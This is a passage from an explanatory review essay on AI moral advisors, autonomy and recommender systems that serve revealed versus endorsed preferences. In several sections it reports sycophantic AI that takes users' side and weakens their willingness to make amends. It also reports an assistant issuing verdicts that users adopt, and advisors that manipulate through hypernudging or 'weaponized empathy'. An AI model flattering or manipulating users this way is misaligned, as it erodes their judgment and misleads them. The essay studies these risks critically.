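Chatbots that deliver motivational interviewing have been studied for longer, but the evidence for them isn't much stronger. Karve, Calpey and colleagues (2025), in *New Doc on the Block*, found 15 studies published between 2018 and early 2025. Only three were randomized trials, all with daily smokers. Their main outcomes were measures such as smokers' motivation to quit and how they felt about the chatbot, not whether they quit. Two of the three trials compared a sympathetic chatbot with a confrontational one, so they can't show whether either was better than no chatbot.

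Three of the 15 studies reported substantial changes in behavior. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) still described the evidence as limited. The study assessed the quality of a chatbot's replies but not what users did after reading them.

In some trials of other chatbots, researchers did ask participants about results. In 2019 Olga Perski and colleagues reported a trial with about 57,000 smokers using an app to help them quit. A randomly chosen group also had a supportive chatbot. Among those who answered a survey a month later, 80% of the chatbot group and 73% of the others said they weren't smoking. But only 20% of the chatbot group and 10% of the others answered, and people who had started smoking again may have been less likely to reply. In 2022 Nicky Terblanche and colleagues reported that,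 by participants' own accounts, a chatbot coach helped people progress toward their goals over ten months about as much as human coaches did in a similar trial.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots can help people do things they already want to do. But none of these studies measured whether people became more honest, fairer or kinder, and none gave a randomly chosen group feedback on the gap between their own values and their recorded behavior. An experiment like the one with the Italian teachers, with an AI system giving the feedback and researchers observing real decisions, would be much more informative than another week of usability ratings.

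### When people accept a wrong description of themselves

Users can correct an AI's mistakes only if they notice them. Experiments on choice blindness suggest that people often don't notice, even when the mistake is about an opinion they gave minutes earlier.

In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a paper survey about moral questions. A trick built into the clipboard reversed the meaning of two statements each person had already rated. When the researchers asked people to explain their answers, 69% missed at least one reversal. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of their original answers.

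The effect can last beyond the conversation. In 2018, Strandberg and colleagues gave 140 people false reports of their own answers on political issues. People corrected only about half of the false answers. A week later, their opinions had moved toward those answers, and the shift was larger among people who had also explained the reasons for them. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 232 people.

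This is a particular problem for feedback that begins by asking people to defend a value. Asking the parent why a value matters probably strengthens her commitment if she wrote it herself, but if an AI inferred it wrongly, the question might lead her to adopt it. She would then feel guilty about falling short of a value she hadn't cared about before the system told her she held it.

Choice-blindness experiments may overstate this danger, because the participants thought they were looking at their own answers. People who know that an inference came from an AI may be more skeptical of it. But the man whose concern for his country's security the model had underestimated accepted its explanation that he had never mentioned the subject. He said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or the fluent explanation may have led him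 to give up a value he held. Yun and colleagues suspect the latter, but one remark isn't enough evidence to tell.

One safeguard is to keep each value in the user's original words, with the date, and to label separately anything the system has inferred. The parent could then check what she had said instead of relying on memory. Links to the evidence also help. Most of Tempo's users said they could follow its reasoning when they could trace a striving through activities and actions, but fewer than half said so when they saw only screenshots.

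### Telling people what they want to hear

An AI can also fail by agreeing too readily. One student who tried GROW complained that it "always agrees with me" and wished it asked more questions. Researchers call this sycophancy, and it can give people excuses they might otherwise have to invent. If the parent tells a sycophantic advisor that she spent all evening on her phone, it may reply that she deserved some time to herself, whether or not that is true.

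*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments on conflicts between people, in which participants either read an AI's response to a hypothetical conflict or chatted with an AI. Those who encountered a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair the conflict than those whose AI was less ready to take their side. The difference was 28% for the hypothetical conflict and 10% for the live chat. The sycophantic AI's users also rated its responses as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

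The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to raise that person's point of view. This may be why they made people less willing to make amends, though the researchers examined it only as an exploratory question. If that is the reason, an advisor might do some good just by asking how the evening looked to the children.

This is the closest any of the AI studies come to measuring moral conduct, since repairing a conflict usually means apologizing or treating someone better. But the researchers measured people's willingness to repair a conflict, not whether they did. They also compared one AI with another, so it isn't clear whether the sycophantic AI made people less willing than they would have been without any AI, or the other AI made them more willing. The second possibility would suggest that gap feedback can help.

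People gave higher ratings to the AI that left them less willing to make amends, so a company that adjusts its advisor to raise user ratings may make it worse at pointing out gaps. Usability scores like those for GROW and KRIYA can't be used to detect this, because a flattering system could score just as well.

### When an advisor's advice doesn't match its own values

AI systems can also have something like a value-behavior gap. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested for this gap with 4,941 requests for advice. For each request, a language model first rated whether the advice should encourage each of Schwartz's ten broad values, discourage it, or do neither. The model then wrote the advice, and other models judged which values it promoted.

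GPT-4o scored 0.45 on a scale where 1 means that the advice matched the ratings perfectly and random answers score about 0.30. Its score fell to 0.42 when it had to reason through the problem in writing first. In a comparison of four models on the same 500 requests, reasoning also lowered the score for three of them, but raised it slightly for Gemini-3-Flash, from 0.48 to 0.50. All four are much less capable than today's best models, which may score higher or lower.

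Some of this gap probably comes from how the researchers measured it. They counted advice that didn't mention a value as neutral toward it, so a short, sensible reply could look inconsistent just for leaving out some of what the model had rated as worth encouraging. The models that judged the advice also disagreed with human judges fairly often. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on what an advisor says about itself. If the parent asks whether it favors careers or families, its answer may not predict what it encourages when she describes her evening.

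Rakshit and colleagues also tried to close the gap with a second system that compared the values in a model's output with a target and corrected the differences. This worked better when the system rewrote the final advice than when it corrected only the reasoning behind it. This is a form of gap feedback, but it has an advantage over feedback to people because the system could replace the bad advice before anyone saw it.

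## Would such AI systems support autonomy or erode it?

An AI advisor could describe a gap accurately and still leave a person less in charge of her own life. Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values and reasons, though philosophers disagree about what makes a value one's own. Most people who have proposed AI moral advisors think the systems can support autonomy if they help people reason instead of telling them what to do. Nobody has tested this with a purpose-built advisor, but a large study of ordinary chatbot conversations found that some people want the AI to judge for them.

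### What makes a value one's own

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. An unwilling drug addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving. On Frankfurt's account, people act autonomously when they want to be moved by the desire they act on. If the parent with the phone log hates that she reaches for her phone at seven, she resembles the unwilling addict, and a chart that helps her stop makes her more autonomous. If she thinks it over and is content with her three hours, an app that kept pressing her to change would be interfering.

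On this account, autonomy depends only on how a person's desires fit together now. Suppose an app spends a year telling the parent, always when she is tired, that good mothers never look at a screen, until she wholeheartedly agrees. She then acts on desires she wants to have, so she counts as autonomous. Frankfurt largely accepted this consequence, since he thought it didn't matter how people came to identify with their desires.

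Other philosophers think it does matter. John Christman proposed in 1991, roughly, that a value is someone's own only if she wouldn't have resisted acquiring it had she paid attention to the process. The year of messages fails this test if the parent would have objected on learning how the app timed them. A single accurate chart that she can dispute passes easily.

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, combines the two approaches. He thinks autonomy requires people to identify with their values after some reflection and have the self-control to act on them, so helping someone do what she values can increase her autonomy. Drawing on the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, he also argues that whatever changes a person should involve her, work through her reasoning and not abruptly break her sense of who she is. A drug that made someone more altruistic would not meet these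 conditions even if she agreed to take it, because she would be a passive recipient. In therapy, she can notice the changes as they happen and reject some of them.

Neither test is easy to apply. People get most of their values from parents, friends and advertising without examining how, so a strict historical test would count few of those values as their own. Frankfurt's test can be applied by asking the person, but the answer may be unreliable, since people in the choice-blindness experiments sincerely defended opinions they had never given. A cautious designer would therefore apply both tests, asking whether the parent endorses the value now and whether she would still endorse it after learning how the app had influenced her.

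An AI's ability to know what a person values most may also depend on whether that person has already decided. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) contrast the idea that people discover who they are with the idea, which they associate with Frankfurt, that people partly create themselves by choosing which desires to endorse. Their example is an environmentalist whose family lives a long flight away. If she has a settled self to discover, an AI that studies her past could be right or wrong about whether family or the climate matters more to her. If she settles the question by deciding, the AI may have nothing to predict yet, and a confident prediction could interfere with her decision. Giubilini and colleagues think both ideas are partly right, and that the self is fairly stable for months but changes over years.

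### The advisors that have been proposed

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, proposed a system based on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Their advisor would share those traits but take its values from the user. If Flora, the diner from the earlier example, told it that she wanted to limit her carbon footprint, it could work out which lunch would do that. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that this would respect and even enhance her moral autonomy. The argument is plausible for someone who knows what she values and lacks only information, but the advisor wouldn't help her question those values.

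Lara prefers an assistant modeled on Socrates, which he first proposed with Jan Deckers. It would supply facts, point out vague words and faulty logic, and ask questions such as "Why do you think this is the best reason?" It would follow rules of good reasoning without favoring any conclusion. Giubilini and colleagues doubt that this is neutral, because an emphasis on logical rigor may leave too little room for emotion. That would worry anyone who thinks Huck Finn's sympathy for Jim guided him better than his arguments did. Jon Rueda, a philosopher who supports the idea, said in Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (2023) that nobody had yet developed the assistant commercially but that companies had contacted Lara about it.

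O'Neill and colleagues distinguish help given before a decision from help given while the person is deciding, and gap feedback is usually the first kind. They describe a "moral psychologist" function, in which the system looks for patterns in a person's judgments and identifies conflicts between her moral views and her actions. They see uses for such assistants but worry about them more than the other philosophers do.

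*Design Sketches* (2026), a rough note from the research group Forethought, describes two systems that go further. A reflection coach draws on a person's journals, voice notes and calendar. It lets her do most of the talking, helps her separate what she wants from what she thinks she should want, and sometimes pushes back. A "guardian angel" runs constantly across her email, chats and phone, and watches for moments when she is about to act against her stated values. Depending on how serious the problem looks, it might do nothing, show a faint visual cue, ask a question or give an explicit warning. It could also alert someone she trusts, if she has opted in. A simple version would notice an angry email and suggest sending it later.

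Forethought defends the system by saying it would aim for what the user will endorse later, not what she wants on impulse. Acting before the lapse probably also makes the feedback more effective, as the live shower display did, but it makes the system more intrusive. Forethought recognizes that people may find guardian angels paternalistic and suggests that "catching silly mistakes" may be a better way to present them. That could make things worse, because a parent who installed an app to catch silly mistakes hasn't clearly agreed to let it comment on how she raises her children.

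The proposal closest to gap feedback is iSAGE, a hypothetical system that Giubilini and colleagues call a "moral mirror." A language model would learn from the user's writing, conversations and records of behavior. They imagine Alex, who cares deeply about her family but has taken a job with long hours and a lot of travel. iSAGE detects from her calendar and email that she is visiting home less often, and it suggests video calls before her trips. It would give its reasons and its level of confidence, and Alex could reject its feedback. Giubilini and colleagues think that even rejecting it would teach her something, because she would have to consider whether the description fit. They also point out that people remember their own choices in self-serving ways, which a record could correct.

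But iSAGE would also tell Alex that family has become less important to her over the past year, relative to her career. This is based largely on the same missed visits. They could mean that she still values family as much but isn't acting on it, or that she now values it less, and she would need different advice in each case.

### Should the advisor hold people to their old values?

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the Anchoring Problem. He imagines an advisor that builds one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be, then gives the advice most likely to bring the two closer. In his example, the user's generous host offers her a dish with meat. According to the advisor's models, she is a lapsed vegetarian who wants to be strict again. When the advisor brings this up, she replies that she doesn't identify with that description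 at all.

| What may have happened | What she might say | What the advisor should do |
|---|---|---|
| The advisor misunderstood her | "I never thought eating meat was wrong. I was saving money." | Correct its model |
| Her values changed | "I used to think it was wrong, but I don't any more." | Update its model |
| She still holds the value but is excusing a lapse, or doesn't know her own mind | Either of the above | Keep the value and ask more |

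If an AI advisor holds a user to her earlier commitment to vegetarianism, it may ignore a real change of mind. If it accepts whatever she says now, it gives her an easy excuse whenever a value becomes inconvenient. The advisor can't tell from her words alone whether she has changed her mind or is making an excuse, because she could say the same thing in either case.

Lang proposes that the advisor and the user reason together, which he calls co-reasoning. The advisor brings patterns from the user's past, she brings what she has felt and experienced, and both have to give reasons. By default, the advisor assumes she will keep a value unless something has changed, and it asks for a fuller explanation when a change is large, sudden and poorly justified. At the host's table, it might ask whether she used to think eating meat was wrong, how she felt when it reminded her of that, and what is different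 now. It should accept the change if she has spent months reading about farming and now objects only to factory farms, but keep the old value for now if she says only that the stew smells wonderful.

Lang relies partly on the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of akrasia. Callard thinks a person who acts against her better judgment has two ways of valuing that she can't hold in view together, like the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. The person endorses one after deliberation but acts on a reason that comes from the other. Lang would have the advisor support the endorsed one by default, but he allows that the other may be a value she is only beginning to grasp, as Huck's may have been.

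Co-reasoning is better than blind loyalty to either the old value or the new one, and it would make an advisor less sycophantic. But it depends heavily on asking people to justify themselves. In the experiment on harming the environment, that kept hypocrisy induction from working. Someone who has to explain why tonight is different will probably find an explanation, and an articulate person will find a better one. Arpaly's chemistry student, Emily, would do badly at co-reasoning because she couldn't put into words why she should leave her degree.

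Lang also suggests that an advisor could treat feelings of dissonance as evidence that the user still holds the old value. He concedes that this evidence can mislead. People who leave a strict religion, for example, may feel guilty for years about breaking rules they no longer believe in.

The burden of proof is also uneven. The user has to explain why her value changed, even though she may have typed the old one in two minutes while installing the app. Lang says the advisor wouldn't veto or coerce her, only refuse to revise its model without good reasons. But until it does revise the model, it will keep bringing up vegetarianism at meals.

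One way around this is to separate what the advisor records about the user from what it raises with her. It can keep her earlier statement with its date, leave open whether she has changed her mind, and still drop the subject when she asks. It could offer to check again in a month, when the stew is no longer in front of her. This doesn't solve Lang's problem, which requires telling the three cases apart reliably, but it makes the problem matter less. The drawback is that some people will talk themselves out of values they would have been glad to keep. Those who know they do this could ask in advance to be held to a value for a fixed time, as someone quitting smoking might ask a friend.

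### Influence, surveillance and guilt

Even an advisor that uses only the person's own values has to choose which of those values to raise. If the parent's app reports only on her children, it pushes her toward them without telling her anything false. O'Neill and colleagues argue that no advisor can be fully personal, because its designers decide what it detects, which options it presents and in what order. They doubt that users could ever adequately check whether such a system was serving their own values or somebody else's.

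Lang replies that nobody can convey information without some influence, and that advertisers, campaigns and friends influence us all the time. An advisor would at least start from the user's own commitments and have her consent. Influence alone is therefore a weak objection, but Lang's reply doesn't address the point about checking. People know roughly what an advertiser wants and can discount the ad accordingly. The parent could better judge her app if she chose which values it covered and each report listed what it had left out, such as the calls to her sister.

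Surveillance is a more serious problem. O'Neill and colleagues list people who would want to see a record of someone's moral views and conduct, including employers, landlords, security services and divorce lawyers. Blackmailers would also find it useful. Gap feedback creates an especially damaging record because it puts people's failures next to their own statements about what matters. In a custody dispute, a lawyer could use a year of phone logs against a parent who had written, "Evenings with my children matter to me more than almost anything."

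Giubilini and colleagues suggest running the model on the user's own device, and Forethought wants guardian angels to keep data there where possible. That would protect the parent from the company and from many leaks, but not from a court order or someone who knows her passcode. The record would also cover her husband, children and sister, who may never have agreed to it. O'Neill and colleagues add that data from users could reveal the likely views of similar people who never used the system.

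An advisor could also use guilt to pressure people. Giubilini and colleagues worry that an environmentalist who learns how far she falls short might give up on the cause, as people in some hypocrisy experiments seem to have done. But guilt doesn't necessarily threaten autonomy. If the parent feels guilty because an accurate chart shows her something she cares about, she is responding to a reason. Guilt is more of a threat if the app chooses its words and timing to make her feel bad.

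Lara draws a similar line between two kinds of nudges, which steer people without removing any options. Some prompt people to stop and think, while others exploit mental shortcuts to get a particular result. AI makes the second kind more powerful because a system can learn what has worked on one person and keep adjusting. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls this "hypernudging." Suppose the app learns that the parent puts her phone down fastest after seeing a photo of her son looking sad. She might be grateful for the result, and Frankfurt's account gives her little reason to object. But on the historical account, it matters that the app worked around her judgment.

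### Dependence and the loss of moral skill

In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) worry that people who rely on moral advice will get worse at judging for themselves. They distinguish deferring to someone from being inspired by them. Sonja defers to Rahij if she takes his word that it's raining, and is inspired by him if he points at the window and she looks for herself. The difference hardly matters for rain, but someone who accepts that an act is wrong without understanding why can't work out what to do in a new case.

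Landes and colleagues therefore object to "authority machines," which might tell Flora to order the vegan pizza. She might eat more ethically while using such a machine but be no better without it. They put Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor in this group because users enter their principles and can then follow the results without thinking. They prefer "inspiration machines," which might ask Flora why she would choose the pizza over the steak. They include Lara's assistant and iSAGE in this second group.

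That classification seems generous to iSAGE. In one sample reply, it tells the user which decision a person with her history would probably make, and she could easily treat that as an instruction. Landes and colleagues accept that wording alone doesn't determine how a reply should be classified. "Are you sure you want to order steak?" is a question, but it can work as a command. Much depends on whether the user thinks about it.

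O'Neill and colleagues give a similar example. If Flora eats her grandmother's chicken only because an assistant recommended it, she hasn't recognized that her grandmother's effort deserves appreciation, and she will have learned nothing to guide her at the next family meal. People sometimes defer to human advisors too, but a human can answer for bad advice in a way software may not be able to.

The usual reply, that some skills aren't worth keeping, doesn't remove the worry about losing moral judgment. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how people use an AI assistant, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. They point out that someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS hasn't lost control of her life, but people clearly do need moral judgment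 to judge by their own values.

The size of the danger is unknown because the case for moral deskilling rests on analogies. Landes and colleagues cite research in which heavy GPS users had worse spatial memory, but also research in which professional Go players improved after studying how AI plays. Go is an encouraging example, but unlike parenting, it has a clear winner. A plain record of conduct is probably less risky than advice, because the parent still has to decide what makes a good evening. But she might stop noticing for herself when her attention has wandered.

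### Who controls the advisor

An advisor that knows what motivates someone is valuable to anyone who wants to sell her something. Yun and colleagues, who inferred people's values from their chats, warn of "weaponized empathy," in which a system uses its understanding of someone's values against her interests. The parent's app could do this without lying. If she pays by the month, the company earns more the longer she feels she is falling short. The app could also recommend a paid family outing just after showing her a bad chart.

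Governments could use the same technology to expose political dissidents, as O'Neill and colleagues mention. A state could also decide which values an advisor raises. Forethought uses the phrase "fallen angels" for systems that closely resemble the ones it describes but constrain or manipulate people.

Lang replies that many personalized advisors are safer than one central system imposed by a state, and he assumes that people would adopt them voluntarily. That helps only if the advisors are independent. One company could give millions of advisors the same hidden preference, and each user would see only her own advice. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that people should be wary of highly personalized assistants until there are much better technical and legal protections for moral data. That seems right for systems that build a detailed model of someone's values, though a phone that only counts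 minutes is less of a threat.

### What people ask AI to do for them

The best evidence on what happens in practice comes from Sharma and colleagues, who analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for conversations that could leave people with less accurate beliefs, value judgments that weren't really their own, or actions that didn't fit their values. Transcripts rarely show what someone values or does later, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms. A Claude model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe."

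Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgments and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Mild cases occurred in about 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these harms, compared with less than 1% on software development. An advisor's talks with the parent about her evenings would fall under relationships and lifestyle, the riskiest topic.

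In most of the worrying conversations about values, users asked for a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?" Claude often gave one, calling partners "toxic" or "manipulative," and users rarely pushed back. Some people sent romantic or family messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once. One summary of these cases includes the phrase "it wasn't me." Anthropic concludes that people were voluntarily giving up their judgment and Claude was going along with it. These users wanted more direction than was good for them, whereas philosophers have worried mostly about advisors that push too hard.

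In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values, but people who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave good ratings. Immediate ratings may therefore reward an advisor for taking over people's decisions, just as they can reward flattery.

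Training may not correct this. Sharma and colleagues had a Claude model write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. They then selected the replies that scored highest on a preference model, a system used to score replies during training. This preference model had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, but selecting by its scores barely changed how often the replies were disempowering.

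The researchers found no confirmed cases in which Claude had distorted someone's value judgments. This isn't very reassuring, because their method relied on signs such as regret within the same conversation, and someone who had fully adopted Claude's values would have nothing to regret. She might have lost no autonomy on Frankfurt's account but a good deal on the historical account, and transcripts like these wouldn't show that loss.

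The study has other limits. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but two random ratings on a four-level scale would be that close 63% of the time. The worrying patterns became more common in user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, possibly only because different people were leaving ratings. The study also had no comparison group of people who took the same problems to a friend, who might call a partner toxic just as quickly. And Claude is a general assistant that wasn't built to report value-behavior gaps.

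Still, the findings suggest a practical problem for Socratic advisors, which respond to "am I wrong?" with another question and have to compete with chatbots that answer directly. Landes and colleagues acknowledge that people expect digital assistants to make choices easier.

### Conditions for leaving people in charge

The app should ask for consent to each use separately. The parent might let it count her screen time but not read her messages, and let it mention her children but not her marriage. Lang notes that people can't easily predict how a personalized system will affect them, so agreeing once at installation isn't enough. After a month, the app could show her everything it had inferred and ask whether she wants to continue. She can't consent for her husband or sister, so the app should record as little about them as possible.

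She should also be able to see and correct those inferences, as Tempo's users could. The app should give reasons for its advice in a form that lets her dispute them.

Changing a stated value should take no more effort than entering it did. The app may ask the user why, once, but the change shouldn't depend on her answer. This should hold whether she makes the value more or less demanding, so that the design doesn't favor either direction.

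Leaving should also be easy, because an advisor that people couldn't leave would be a supervisor. She needs to be able to pause the app or delete her records without a parting message about her children. Some people will leave just when the feedback becomes useful, and that is a real loss.

Finally, the company should judge the advisor by what users, including those who left, think of its influence weeks later. The company could also invite users to switch the advisor off for a month. If the parent can still tell a good evening from a bad one without a chart, she probably hasn't come to depend on the advisor for that judgment.

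## Should AI serve the preferences people reveal or those they endorse?

A system that picks what someone sees next can try to serve her revealed preferences, which an observer infers from her choices, or her endorsed preferences, which she would stand by after informed reflection. For the parent with the phone log, the first might mean more short videos in the evening and the second fewer. Serving revealed preferences alone can leave people worse off by their own standards. But nobody has a reliable way to find out what a person would endorse, and a system that tries may influence the answer.

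### Inferring preferences from choices

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938. If someone could have had tea or coffee at the same price and took the tea, an observer can conclude, without asking her, that she preferred tea. Choosing usually means giving something up, so choices are harder to fake than survey answers, and an online platform records millions of them for free.

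We can infer what someone wants from her choice only if she understood her options and picked the one she wanted. In 2008 John Beshears and three other economists distinguished revealed preferences from "normative" preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They listed five conditions under which the two tend to differ: people choose passively, the options are complex, they have little experience with them, someone is marketing to them, or the costs and benefits come at different times. For example, many more employees save for retirement when their employer enrolls them automatically than when they have to sign up, although they are free to choose either way. The default would have little effect if their choices reflected settled preferences.

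A feed of short videos meets several of these conditions. The next video starts unless the parent stops it, advertisers pay for her attention, and she has fun now but feels the loss of her evening later.

Choices also depend on what everyone else is doing. In a 2025 study, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that college students would have to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram while their friends stayed, but on average would pay to have everyone leave, themselves included. Their daily use shows that they don't want to be left out, but they may still wish the apps didn't exist.

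### An impulsive self and a reflective one

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a platform can lead people to spend hours they regret even if its only aim is to make them happy. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away.

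Kleinberg and colleagues' model divides a user into two selves. The reflective self gets an average value of $\bar v$ from each item while she still wants to watch, and gives up $W$, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing. After each item, she wants another with probability $q$. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability $p$, which they call "moreishness", the item hooks her and she goes on to the next one. The reflective self can leave only when the impulsive self isn't hooked.

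On average, she wants $1/(1-q)$ items and then watches another $p/(1-p)$ that she doesn't want. Therefore:

$$\text{items watched} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{value to her} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The reflective self sees this coming, so she doesn't open the app at all if the value would be negative.

Suppose the parent watches three-minute videos. Each is worth 3 points to her while she still wants them, and three minutes of whatever she would otherwise do is worth 1 point. If $q$ is 0.95, she wants 20 videos, or an hour. The table shows what happens as the platform selects videos that are more gripping but otherwise no better.

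| Chance that a video hooks her (*p*) | Videos she wanted | Videos she didn't want | Total time | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 60 minutes | 40 points |
| 0.909 | 20 | 10 | 90 minutes | 30 points |
| 0.952 | 20 | 20 | 120 minutes | 20 points |
| 0.976 | 20 | 40 | 180 minutes | 0 points |

In the last row, she gains 40 points in the first hour (20 videos, each worth 2 points more than the alternative) and loses all 40 over the next two. A platform that tracks only time would record that her use had tripled. If it made the videos any more gripping, she would delete the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness changes, the setting that maximizes use leaves the user with no value. They think this could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly quit.

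Minutes watched don't show on their own which kind of change has happened. Suppose the platform instead finds videos that hold her interest longer without hooking her, so that she wants 30 of them. She watches for 90 minutes and gets 60 points, whereas in the table's second row she watches for 90 minutes and gets 30 points. Her phone log would look the same in both cases, so an independent app that rearranged her feed based on her activity would have the same problem as the platform.

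A thriller may be more moreish than a dull film and also more enjoyable on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when the value of content rises with its moreishness, making it somewhat more moreish can help users, but the level that maximizes use still gives them no net benefit.

The model assumes, perhaps optimistically, that users correctly predict how an average session will go. Someone who keeps wrongly believing that tonight will be different could go on using an app that makes her worse off. In 2022 Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated from an experiment that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, which is some evidence that the conflict is real and large. By that estimate, about two-thirds of use has other causes, so time spent is still some evidence of what people want.

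### Recommendations based on what people say they want

In 2023 Poruz Khambatta and colleagues built two kinds of personalized recommendation systems and tested them with 6,488 people. One kind used people's actual preferences, and the other used the preferences they would ideally have. People who received the ideal-based recommendations clicked somewhat less, but they felt better off, were more likely to think they had spent their time well, and would pay more for the service. They also said they were more likely to use it again, which suggests that a company could gain customers even if it gets fewer clicks.

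These results are self-reported, and participants may have rated the service highly because it treated them as the sort of people they would like to be. The experiment can't show whether they would still choose the improving option after a month, on evenings when they were tired.

In a 2025 study, Smitha Milli and colleagues had about 800 Twitter users rate posts that the platform's engagement-based algorithm had chosen for them, along with posts they would have seen in a chronological feed. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% of the chronological ones, and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38%. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they didn't prefer those posts to the chronological ones. Across all topics, however, they slightly preferred the algorithm's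 choices.

The researchers then worked out what people would have seen if the ranking had followed their answers about which posts they wanted. That feed had less anger and hostility, but also fewer posts from the other political side, which could reinforce echo chambers. It isn't clear that people would endorse such a feed. A quick answer about whether you want to see a post is a stated preference, and you might answer differently after thinking about how you want to form your political views.

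In 2025 Farnaz Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let users weight Schwartz's values, such as benevolence or achievement, and reordered the posts in their feeds to match. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, users could create feeds that reflected their chosen values and differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement. The experiments show that people can use such controls, but not that using them makes people more benevolent.

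Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to change what 1,256 people saw on X (formerly Twitter) for ten days in 2024. People who saw fewer posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms came to feel about two points warmer toward that party on a 100-point scale. The experiment shows that outsiders can reorder a real feed without the platform's help, and that even a short change can affect people. It doesn't test whether it is better to follow endorsed preferences, because the researchers, rather than the users, decided which posts to move.

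Using AI can also harm people in ways they don't notice when they choose to use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than those who stopped for a day (*p* = 0.03), spent more time socializing and met more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after they went back to using AI. In written answers, participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

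A person may be sensible each time she asks a chatbot instead of a colleague and still end up talking to people less than she wants. If she hasn't noticed this side effect, her choices can't reveal how she feels about it. However, the participants knew how long they had to abstain and may have expected a longer break to do them more good, so the effect on reported loneliness could be smaller than it looks.

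Forethought proposes a recommender that would combine several kinds of evidence. It would record what a user is drawn to, ask her a few days later which items were worthwhile, and occasionally interview her in more depth. She could also tell it what she wanted right then, such as "something light but not mindless." Using several sources should make it harder for the system to score well on one measure while doing badly on the others.

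There are practical obstacles. People may be poor judges of which articles or videos did them good, and few will fill in questionnaires about what they saw in their feeds days earlier. Advertising-funded platforms would lose money if people spent less time on them, and might block add-ons that reorder their feeds. Forethought thinks users would prefer the better recommender on reflection. That is probably true, but they might still not choose it, because people don't always choose what they prefer on reflection.

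### The case against endorsed preferences

People's stated ideals may be partly for show. If the parent tells a recommender that she wants documentaries about child development, her private viewing history could be better evidence of what she wants. In that case, a system that relied on her statement would keep recommending films she finds tedious and report a gap whenever she watched something else.

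An AI must also decide when to ask someone what she wants. In 1999 Daniel Read, George Loewenstein and Shobana Kalyanaraman found that people who chose films for a later day picked more serious ones than people who chose for the same evening. Both groups revealed their preferences by choosing, but those preferences differed. Defenders of endorsed preferences would usually trust the choice made in advance, when temptation was further away. But someone who plans her Thursday on a Sunday may forget how tired she will be after work, so the plan could be the mistake.

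The conclusion people reach through reflection can also depend on who guides it. Even without the deception used in the choice-blindness experiments, an AI could influence the parent's conclusion by asking about her children before her job, or by giving her figures on screen time but none on exhaustion. "Informed reflection" doesn't specify how much information she needs, or when she has reflected enough.

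The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made a deeper objection in 2016. They criticized what they called preference purification, in which economists try to remove the errors from people's choices and recover their underlying preferences. The method assumes that inside each person is a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, and that psychology only interferes with that agent's choices.

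In one of their examples, a cafeteria customer takes whichever dessert is displayed more prominently, cake on some days and fruit on others. He might do this even if he knew everything about both desserts, including where they are on the counter, and reasoned perfectly, because logic doesn't rule out wanting the cake more when it is in front of him. An economist might call his choices an error and try to work out which dessert he truly prefers, but correcting his reasoning may not leave him with a single preference. Anyone who then decides that he "really" wants fruit is adding a view about what is good for him.

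Kleinberg and colleagues' model is open to this objection because it treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. They acknowledge adopting this perspective, and the mathematics can't justify it. The assumption can be wrong, as it was for Emily, the chemistry student whose misery was a better guide than her considered plans.

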